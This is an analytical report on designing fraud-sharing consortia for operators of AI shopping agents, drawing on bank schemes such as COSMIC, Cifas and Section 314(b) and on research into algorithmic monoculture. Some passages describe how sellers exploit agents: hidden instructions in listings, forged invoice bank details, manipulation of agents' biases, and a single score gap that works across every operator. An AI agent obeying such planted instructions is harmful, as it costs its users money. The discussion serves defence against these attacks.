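A firm that trades with its own money bears the whole loss when its agent accepts bad prices, so it has a strong incentive to look for such losses and fix the agent. But it gains nothing by telling other firms about them. A refund rule wouldn't change that, because the counterparty is entitled to keep its profit.

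## Who may join, and what must members contribute?

A trading firm has little reason to tell others about its losses, but it might share them in return for warnings from other firms. Membership rules can require members to make this exchange. The rules must also discourage careless reports, keep warnings away from fraudsters and stop members from using one another's data to win customers.

Four working schemes handle these problems differently. Banks in Singapore use the COSMIC platform to warn one another about suspicious customers. Cifas runs the UK's National Fraud Database. Early Warning Services, the company behind Zelle, runs a shared database of American bank accounts. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects American financial institutions from lawsuits when they exchange information about suspected crime, but it creates no database.

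| | COSMIC | Cifas | Early Warning | Section 314(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Six banks so far | Organisations that meet Cifas's criteria | Banks and credit unions | Firms with duties to prevent money laundering |
| Must members contribute? | Not yet | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidence needed | Several red flags that reach a secret threshold | Reasonable grounds and rigorous evidence | None for ordinary account records | Suspicion |
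| Permitted uses | Assessing a customer's risk, but never on a warning alone | Preventing and investigating fraud and financial crime | Checking identities, accounts and payments | Identifying crime; deciding whether to deal with someone |
| Main penalty | Action by the central bank | Suspension or expulsion | No access without contributing | Loss of legal protection |

### Who is admitted

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2024), the country's central bank, developed COSMIC with six large banks and launched it in April 2024. The platform covers three risks: the misuse of companies and other legal entities, the misuse of trade finance, and payments that help spread weapons of mass destruction. According to a government statement published by Mondo Visione, banks' duty of confidentiality had stopped them from sharing information about these risks. Parliament passed a law in 2023 that lets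 them share it through COSMIC.

A platform with only six banks is easy to supervise, but criminals can use a bank outside it. In August 2026 the authority said it would add more major banks and more kinds of risk within two years, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026). Fintech News Singapore reports that COSMIC has led banks to file more reports of suspicious transactions and to close "a significant number" of suspicious accounts. Without that number, or a count of the honest customers affected, it is hard to tell how well the platform works. The authority recognises that wider sharing could lead banks to drop honest customers unnecessarily.

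Cifas is more open. Under its articles of association, companies, public bodies and individuals can join if they meet its criteria. Members are normally at risk of fraud and able to share data about it.

Section 314(b) is open to any firm that US law requires to run an anti-money-laundering programme, unless the government has excluded its type of business. These firms include banks, casinos, insurers and brokers, according to FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial crime unit. Firms must register every year. The regulation, *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions* (eCFR), also requires them to take reasonable steps to check that a recipient has registered before they share anything with it. This makes it harder for a fraudster to obtain warnings by posing as a bank.

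### What members must contribute

Consortia usually require reciprocity to discourage free-riding, where a member reads others' reports but files none of its own. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* require members to contribute their own cases in return for searching the database. Members must also report everyone involved in a case against whom the evidence meets the standard of proof, so they can't hold back the most useful names.

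Early Warning calls its version "give-to-get". In 2022 its database held records from 656 million deposit accounts with 586 million owners, according to Early Warning's *The 4 Vs of Big Data Analytics in Banking* (2022). The number of owners exceeds the US population, so it probably includes duplicates or former customers. Members contribute data on ordinary accounts as well as suspicious ones, so a bank can check whether an account belongs to the person it is about to pay.

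Some firms can use this database without contributing to it. BMO's *Account Validation Service Description* describes a service that lets the bank's business customers check who owns an account at another bank. A similar check could have helped the small firm whose agent received an invoice with forged bank details. Operators whose agents pay American suppliers may therefore already be able to use some pooled banking data without forming a consortium.

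Reciprocity can also apply to each type of data separately. UK lenders share credit records under the *Information Sharing Principles of Reciprocity* (2018), which are maintained by SCOR, an industry committee. A lender generally receives only the level of data it contributes. A lender that reports only defaults can't see other lenders' records of customers who pay on time.

Reciprocity doesn't require members to contribute equal amounts of data. Suppose a group of banks finds 1,000 frauds a year, with each bank finding a share proportional to its number of customers. A bank with 40% of the customers files 400 reports and receives 600, while a bank with 1% files 10 and receives 990. Each warning is 40 times as likely to concern a customer of the large bank, so that bank gets about 24 times the small bank's benefit for 40 times as many reports. The large bank still gains, but less per report,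 so a consortium may have to work harder to keep its largest members.

COSMIC and section 314(b) don't require members to contribute information. In Devaraj and Wong's *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* (2024), a DBS executive compared COSMIC to telling a neighbour about a burglary. A sense of responsibility may be enough to get six banks that know each other to share, but the central bank has said it plans to make some sharing compulsory. The central bank can also see everything on the platform, so it would notice a bank that reads others' information without contributing any.

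The US Federal Reserve (2026) told banks that taking part in section 314(b) is voluntary, although FinCEN strongly encourages it. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) notes that it is not yet clear whether bank examiners will come to expect participation. If they do, banks may feel obliged to register, but registering wouldn't require them to report anything.

### How much evidence a report needs

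A low standard of evidence lets members send warnings sooner, but more of the warnings will be wrong. Section 314(b) has the lowest standard of the schemes that name suspects. Banks used to hesitate to share fraud information under it because the law refers only to money laundering and terrorism.

Under FinCEN's guidance of 12 June 2026, banks may also use Section 314(b) to share information about suspected fraud. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) explains that money laundering includes certain transactions with the proceeds of listed crimes, which include many kinds of fraud. A bank that suspects fraud may therefore be looking at money laundering, and it doesn't have to trace the stolen money before sharing its suspicion.

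Banks may also share information while a fraud is happening, report attempts that failed, and warn a bank that has no known connection with the suspect. If the ticket seller described earlier had targeted customers of American banks, the third victim's bank could have warned the others without knowing who was about to pay. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's examples of what banks can share include internet addresses, security camera footage and logins from distant places. Himamauli Das of the consultancy K2 Integrity (2026) notes that the guidance lacks the force of law but leaves banks with "fewer reasons not to participate".

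Cifas asks for more. A member may file a case only if:

- it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime;
- its evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous;
- the person's conduct fits one of Cifas's defined case types; and
- it has refused or withdrawn a product because of the fraud, with exceptions such as a product it is obliged to provide.

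Under the last condition, a bank can't report a customer as a fraudster and keep earning money from him, so it has a reason to be fairly sure before it reports.

According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British financial firms, a Cifas member can file a case in the main database without proof of fraud or a conviction. The member's evidence must be good enough that it could confidently report the matter to the authorities. Cifas runs a separate intelligence service for information that falls short of this standard. It says a member with enough evidence for the main database must file the case there, so the member can't use the intelligence service to avoid the stricter test.

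COSMIC's standard is harder for outsiders to judge. A bank may share a customer's information only if the customer shows several red flags that together reach a threshold. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023 establishing platform to facilitate sharing* (2024) explains that the central bank gives the flags and thresholds to member banks privately. If criminals knew that three flags triggered a report, they could stop at two. But the secrecy also prevents customers from checking whether the thresholds are reasonable.

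### What members may do with a warning

Before relying on a warning, COSMIC's members should consider other sources and give the customer a chance to explain. But the central bank advises against telling customers that they are on the list, because criminals could then hide evidence. A bank therefore has to ask about the behaviour without mentioning the warning. For example, it could ask a furniture importer why it is receiving payments from a chemicals company.

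Members can't pass COSMIC information to outsiders except in narrow circumstances, such as a court order or a police request. Section 314(b) also requires members to keep shared information secure. Separately, US law forbids a bank to reveal whether it has filed a suspicious activity report, a formal notice to the government. Banks preparing a joint report can still discuss it with each other.

Cifas's rule on acting on a match alone is less clear. Its undated leaflet *Information for consumers* says that members must investigate a match before they reject an application. The eight principles say only that members should interpret the data proportionately. For example, a bank could reasonably give an old fraud on a phone contract more weight for a large loan than for a basic account.

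SCOR's principles also forbid UK lenders to use shared data to pick out new prospects or target a particular competitor's customers, because credit records would help them find customers worth taking from a rival. In the earlier example, a bank gained $2,500 a year from sharing records but lost $4,000 to rivals. If a ban on using the data for marketing halved that loss to $2,000, the bank would gain $500 a year overall.

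Such a ban is hard to enforce because a lender can claim it found the customer some other way. SCOR relies largely on lenders to monitor and certify their own compliance, although credit agencies' contracts should include a right to audit the lenders. The Credit Information Market Interim Working Group notes that the UK's financial regulator has acknowledged SCOR's achievements but criticised its effectiveness.

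### What happens to members that break the rules

When Singapore's central bank announced COSMIC, it said it would supervise members and act against those that misused the platform, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore to launch new digital platform to fight illicit banking transactions*. The threat is credible because the central bank also supervises the rest of the banks' business.

Cifas has no such power over its members, but it can censure, suspend or expel them. It reported that members passed 288 of its 305 compliance reviews in 2016, failed four, and had room for improvement in the other 13. The low failure rate could mean that members followed the rules or that the reviews were lenient. Either way, members who expect a review have some reason to keep their records in order.

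Under section 314(b), a firm that breaks the rules on registration, permitted uses or security loses its protection from lawsuits over what it shared. This discourages careless sharing without a supervisor having to check every message. But it doesn't discourage free-riding, because a firm that shares nothing doesn't need the protection.

### Why members need shared definitions

Members can't follow rules on contributions and evidence unless they agree on what they are reporting. In August 2026, X9, a US financial industry standards committee, started a forum to address the disagreement over fraud definitions. Better definitions could also help banks use other companies' records of suppliers, invoices and approvals, which can provide context that banks lack, according to PYMNTS.

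A shared list of sellers could also be misleading if members define a reportable problem differently. Suppose five operators report a shop only when goods don't arrive, while five others report any price more than 5% above the market. A shop with 30 reports might have failed to deliver 30 orders, or it might just be expensive. An operator could also meet its duty to contribute by reporting every slightly high price, while not reporting a hidden instruction that cost it $900.

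X9's approach would suit operators if they defined separate categories for non-delivery, hidden instructions, departures from a mandate and high prices. A report of a high price would need to include the prices and where and when the operator found the market price. Reciprocity could then apply separately to each category, so an operator that reported only fake shops would receive only warnings about fake shops.

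### Applying these rules to operators

Banks need a licence, are fairly few in number, and mostly expect to stay in business for decades. An operator of AI agents may be a large technology company, a small firm that built its own agent, or an exploiter who joins to learn what other members have noticed.

COSMIC's members all know its secret thresholds. This is reasonable for six supervised banks, but an operators' consortium that did the same could show exploiters how to avoid detection. A safer design would have a central body keep the thresholds and give members only a risk score for the seller they ask about.

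Even if the consortium shares only scores, an exploiter who had joined could look up his own shop every hour, then close it and open another as soon as its score rose. The consortium could require a signed mandate for a real purchase with each lookup. The exploiter could pose as his own customer and sign one, but he would leave a record, and an operator that repeatedly looked up shops just before they disappeared would attract suspicion.

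A deposit would also discourage exploiters from joining. Suppose access to the warnings is worth $5,000 to an exploiter, and the consortium has a 25% chance of catching the exploiter and keeping the deposit. A deposit above $20,000 would make joining unprofitable. In general, the deposit has to exceed *V*/*q*, where *V* is the value of access and *q* is the chance of detection. But at 5% interest, tying up $20,000 costs an honest operator $1,000 a year, so a small operator that expected the warnings to save it $800 a year would stay out. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would halve the required deposit and the cost to honest operators.

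Reciprocity works best on firms that expect to remain members. In the earlier example of twenty operators, membership was worth about $465 to each operator per new trick, and an operator could save $200 by hiding a loss. If hiding it carried a 5% risk of expulsion, an operator would need to expect at least nine more tricks for reporting the loss to be worth more than hiding it. A large operator could probably expect that many, but a start-up that might close within months could not, so the consortium might have to make the start-up's reports cheaper or collect them automatically.

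Operators could adapt Cifas's rule that a member must act on its own accusation. An operator would have to stop its agents from buying from a seller before reporting that seller for fraud. An operator that made a false report would therefore lose access to the seller's goods. That loss would not deter an operator that also runs a shop, because it might be glad to stop buying from a competitor. The consortium could ask such an operator for evidence that others can check, like a copy of the page or proof of non-delivery.

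COSMIC's rule against relying on a single warning would be harder to copy, because a bank can spend days questioning a customer, while a shopping agent may have only seconds. The agent could still check the page and compare prices itself, and ask the user about an expensive purchase. Operators would also need a version of SCOR's marketing ban, because a report can reveal which suppliers an operator uses and what its customers buy.

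American operators would also struggle to get the legal protection that banks have. A company that only tells software what to buy is not normally a financial institution, so it couldn't register under section 314(b). An association can register only if all its members are eligible institutions. Banks could share suspicions with one another under this protection, but not with ordinary software companies in the same consortium. Some operators that hold and transfer customers' money might qualify. Even for them, the protection wouldn't cover sharing information about a lawful seller who charges too much, because no crime is suspected.

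Whatever rules it chose, a consortium would also have to deal with false reports, let sellers appeal and comply with competition law.

### What already exists for agents

Card networks have begun to decide which agents they trust. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an approved agent adds a cryptographic signature to its messages to a shop. The shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory, which helps it tell approved shopping agents from unknown bots. Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can pay through its Agent Pay programme.

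These systems mainly protect shops and banks from bad agents and do much less to protect agents from bad shops. Neither system divides losses among operators or requires them to report how their agents were exploited.

Many banks also don't require advance approval. In a survey by Darwinium, which sells fraud detection, 48% of respondents allowed transactions by AI by default and relied on monitoring afterwards. Another 31% blocked them unless someone had explicitly allowed them. An operator that a card network rejected might therefore still find ways for its agents to pay.

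The survey appears in American Banker's *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*, which also describes a new Agentic Payments Alliance. Rain, whose technology lets businesses issue stablecoin-funded cards, formed the alliance in 2026 with Visa, Mastercard and more than twenty other companies. The founding members run it together, and it is recruiting more. Its first projects are shared research and tests on how to identify agents and confirm their permissions. It also plans to lobby on regulation.

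The alliance's announced projects don't include sharing losses or pooling fraud records. It could still become useful for agreeing on definitions, because its members include card networks, payment processors, stablecoin companies and fraud specialists. But the founders include no bank and none of the largest developers of AI models. To pool records of exploited agents, the alliance would need to recruit more companies that run agents.

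Verified identities would make membership rules easier to enforce. If a consortium expelled an operator for hiding losses, it would need to recognise the same owner applying again with a new agent. Its directory would therefore have to record who was legally responsible for each agent, as MATCH does for merchants, and not just the agent's key, which is as easy to replace as a pseudonym.

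## What happens when everyone relies on the same warnings?

Even a consortium with strict membership rules will sometimes warn its members about an honest seller. The seller loses a few sales if one operator makes this mistake alone, but it can no longer sell to AI agents if every operator acts on the same warning.

Suppose twenty operators each wrongly refuse 1% of honest sellers. If their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty refuse a given honest seller is 0.01²⁰, which is effectively zero. If all twenty follow one list with the same error rate, the chance is 1%.

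With 10,000 honest sellers, the twenty operators make about 2,000 wrong refusals on average, whether they share a list or make errors independently. When their errors are independent, about 1,800 sellers lose at least one operator's business, but only about ten lose more than two operators. With a shared list, 100 sellers lose all twenty.

The figure of 10⁻⁴⁰ makes separate judgement look better than it is. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that the amount of excess agreement a researcher finds depends on what the researcher assumes independent decisions would look like. Some honest sellers, such as new shops with few reviews, look suspicious to everyone. The table shows how much this matters for a million honest sellers:

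| Source of the errors | Honest sellers each operator refuses | Honest sellers all twenty refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1 seller in 50 looks suspicious, and each operator refuses half of these | 10,000 | Almost certainly 0 |
| 1 seller in 90 looks suspicious, and each operator refuses 90% of these | 10,000 | About 1,350 |
| One shared list | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A shared list therefore does less additional harm if the operators already tend to refuse the same sellers.

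### Why firms share a judgement anyway

Algorithmic monoculture is researchers' term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can make its own ranking of the candidates or use a shared one that is more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

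If two firms hire from the same ranking of candidates, the second to choose has to take someone lower on the list instead of getting a fresh opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, a shared ranking can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither used it. This can happen without any attack or unexpected event.

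The proof doesn't apply directly to shopping agents, because many agents can buy from the same shop. But operators face a similar conflict. Suppose an operator's own check refuses 2% of honest sellers, while a shared list refuses 1%. Each operator does better by switching to the list. If two operators used their own checks and their errors were independent, both would refuse the same honest seller 0.04% of the time. If they both used the list, this would happen 1% of the time, or 25 times as often. The operators have little reason to care, since their agents can buy elsewhere.

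Hedden and Raghavan (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026) reply that a shared algorithm doesn't necessarily exclude more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job however the firms choose. They accept that a shared algorithm does exclude more people if firms take everyone above a fixed pass mark. Fraud screening is closer to a pass mark, because operators don't have to approve a set number of sellers. Users will still buy their headphones from somebody, so honest sellers as a group may lose few sales, but the honest sellers on the list lose theirs to competitors.

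Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm may make unfair decisions easier to find and correct. If a consortium removes a wrong entry, the seller can return to all twenty operators at once. With separate systems, the seller might have to appeal to each operator that had refused it.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the harm from shared advice in one model of a hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. That is somewhat reassuring about the average result, but it doesn't help the few people whom everyone rejects.

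### Evidence from hiring

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, devised a way to measure this concentration:

excess = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

A value of 1 means the systems fail the same people no more often than chance would predict. For two operators that follow the same list with a 1% error rate, the value is 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100.

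The researchers trained models to predict, for example, whether people had jobs or health insurance. When the models learned from the same people's records instead of separate samples, they were generally wrong about the same people more often, while their average error barely changed. An operator that watched only its own error rate would therefore miss the problem. Building on the same pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, failures overlapped more among models trained from scratch than among those built on a shared model.

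*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later studied real decisions, using about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation every time. If the ten decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 42%, about 0.02% of people would be rejected every time, though this rough figure ignores differences between positions.

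For comparison, they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. The jobs and the measure of success differed between the two studies, so the comparison isn't a clean test of what shared software does.

The team also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants who applied for a realistic range of jobs would need to submit 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. A wrongly listed seller might find it harder than a job applicant to find alternatives, because few operators may be outside the consortium.

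Most of these employers used different models, but the models drew on the same game results, which pymetrics reused for 330 days. Operators that ran their own models on a consortium's data could make the same mistakes as one another. However, the study had no independent measure of ability, so some of the people rejected every time may have been poor candidates for the jobs they chose. Similarly, many of the sellers that every operator refuses will be fraudsters.

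### Dependence by design

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that fraud consortia make banks dependent on the same data. Banks choose this dependence because shared data improves their detection. A few companies also supply much of the industry's fraud scoring, so one faulty update could affect many banks. False positives could then rise suddenly, with many firms declining the same legitimate customers at once. A bank that checked only its own model would not foresee this, because it doesn't know how heavily the others rely on the same data.

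Their model splits each firm's error into a shared part and a separate part:

error = average + *β* × shared signal + √(1 − *β*²) × the firm's own noise

The correlation between two firms' errors is *β*². It is 0.25 if *β* is 0.5, and 0.81 if *β* is 0.9.

Aldridge and Krawciw don't estimate *β* for any real consortium. They simulate this kind of crowding with two trading agents that follow the same news. The chance that both lose money in the same period rises from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% under stress. The data are synthetic, and Aldridge and Krawciw chose the settings to produce these two figures.

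Most of the rise comes from each agent's own chance of a loss, which the simulation increases from 60% in calm markets to 85% under stress. At those rates, two independent agents would both lose money 36% of the time in calm markets and 72% under stress, so the shared signal adds only about 3 percentage points in calm markets and 7 under stress. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure it for fraud data.

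In August 2007, forced selling by one or more large funds spread losses to other funds that held similar shares but had no formal connection with them. AI trading agents could cause similar losses if they all sold a share in response to the same warning. Their selling would push the price down and lose them money even if the warning was false.

### One gap that works everywhere

A shared score also gives exploiters a single target. Suppose twenty operators each screen sellers with their own software. An exploiter has to spend $1,000 to find a listing that gets past one screen, and then earns $300 from that operator, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If all twenty rely on one score, the same $1,000 gets the listing past every operator, and the exploiter earns $6,000, for a profit of $5,000.

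But many operators build on the same few AI models, so their screens may already have the same gaps. Suppose twelve operators build their screens on one model, six on another and two on a third, and that a listing that gets past one screen gets past every screen built on the same model. Without any consortium, the exploiter would make $2,600 from the first group and $800 from the second, and ignore the third, for a total of $3,400. The shared score therefore adds $1,600 to the exploiter's profit, not $5,000.

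Several studies suggest that models' errors already overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

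Changing supplier may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Copies of the same model add even less variety than their number suggests. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten agents built on the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for *n* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation *ρ* is

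effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.68, this gives 1.4.

Results from shopping tests are more mixed, with some tricks working on many models and others needing to be adapted to each one. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that ratings, prices and persuasive nudges strongly influenced models from several developers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that three models all favoured products in the top row of a page but preferred different columns. When an AI system rewrote a product's description to appeal to agents, its share of purchases rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model.

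Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a marketplace and its sellers learning by trial and error to exploit a shopping agent's biases. This reduced the benefit to shoppers by 37%. When only the sellers learned and the marketplace kept ranking products by quality, shoppers did slightly better than before. The simulation used a formula instead of a real AI model, but it suggests that how much an exploiter can gain from a shared gap depends partly on the marketplace.

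If somebody reports a loss, a consortium can also close the gap for all its members at once. A shared score is therefore most dangerous when losses go unnoticed, as with small overpayments. The exploiter could then use the same gap for months, while each operator took a passing score as a sign that the seller was safe.

### Ways to rely less on the list

Operators could treat a warning as one input to their own decision, as banks did in Project Hertha's best arrangement. Suppose a list catches 800 of 1,000 fraudulent sellers and wrongly includes 1% of honest ones. Each operator refuses a listed seller only if its own check finds something suspicious, which happens for 90% of the fraudsters and 30% of the honest sellers on the list. A wrongly listed seller can still sell to about 14 of the twenty operators, but 80 more fraudsters get past each operator than if it refused every listed seller.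 Each operator also needs enough confirmed cases to judge when the list is right, and small operators may not have them.

This works only if the operators' own checks differ from the list and from one another. For trading agents, *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends combining several AI models with software that follows fixed rules. The operator of a shopping agent could use fixed rules to compare prices or match a supplier's bank details. However, operators with separate checks each pay for similar work. If twenty operators each spend $2,000 a month, they spend $40,000 in total, while one shared system might cost far less.

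Letting entries expire would limit how long a mistake lasts. A wrongly listed shop that would earn $2,000 a month from agents loses $120,000 if it stays on the list for five years, as merchants can on MATCH, but $12,000 if the entry lasts six months. But fraudsters could also wait and return. One who took $5,000 each time his six-month entry expired, before operators listed him again, could take $45,000 over the same five years. Entries based on suspicion should therefore expire sooner than those based on confirmed fraud.

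Operators also need a way to find wrong entries, because if every agent refuses a listed seller, nobody makes the purchase that would show the seller is honest. Hedden and Raghavan prove a related result for a simplified setting in which everyone picks whatever looks best so far. Over a long enough period, a group that shares all its information is more likely to miss the best option than several groups that learn separately, because early bad luck can lead everyone to abandon that option.

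To avoid this, operators could let a random sample of refused deals go ahead. Suppose their agents refuse 10,000 deals a month, worth $20 each, and the operators allow 100 of them. If 60 turn out to be fraudulent, the test would cost $1,200, or $60 for each of the twenty operators. The operators would also learn that about 40% of the refusals were wrong, give or take ten percentage points. With $1,000 purchases, the same test would cost $60,000. Testing only cheap purchases would save money but miss sellers who cheat only on large orders. Operators should cover the losses, since few users would want their own purchases used as tests.

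Aldridge and Krawciw propose that firms disclose which shared fraud data they use and how much weight they give it. This could reveal, for example, that nineteen of twenty operators were following a list automatically. Disclosure takes staff time and doesn't fix the problem by itself. Public disclosure would also tell exploiters which score was most worth beating, so operators should report the details only to a regulator or the consortium's central body.

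If a warning about lawful overcharging describes the tactic, an agent can respond by keeping its budget private and comparing prices instead of refusing to buy from the seller. These precautions add only a little time to each purchase, so a mistaken warning does little harm.
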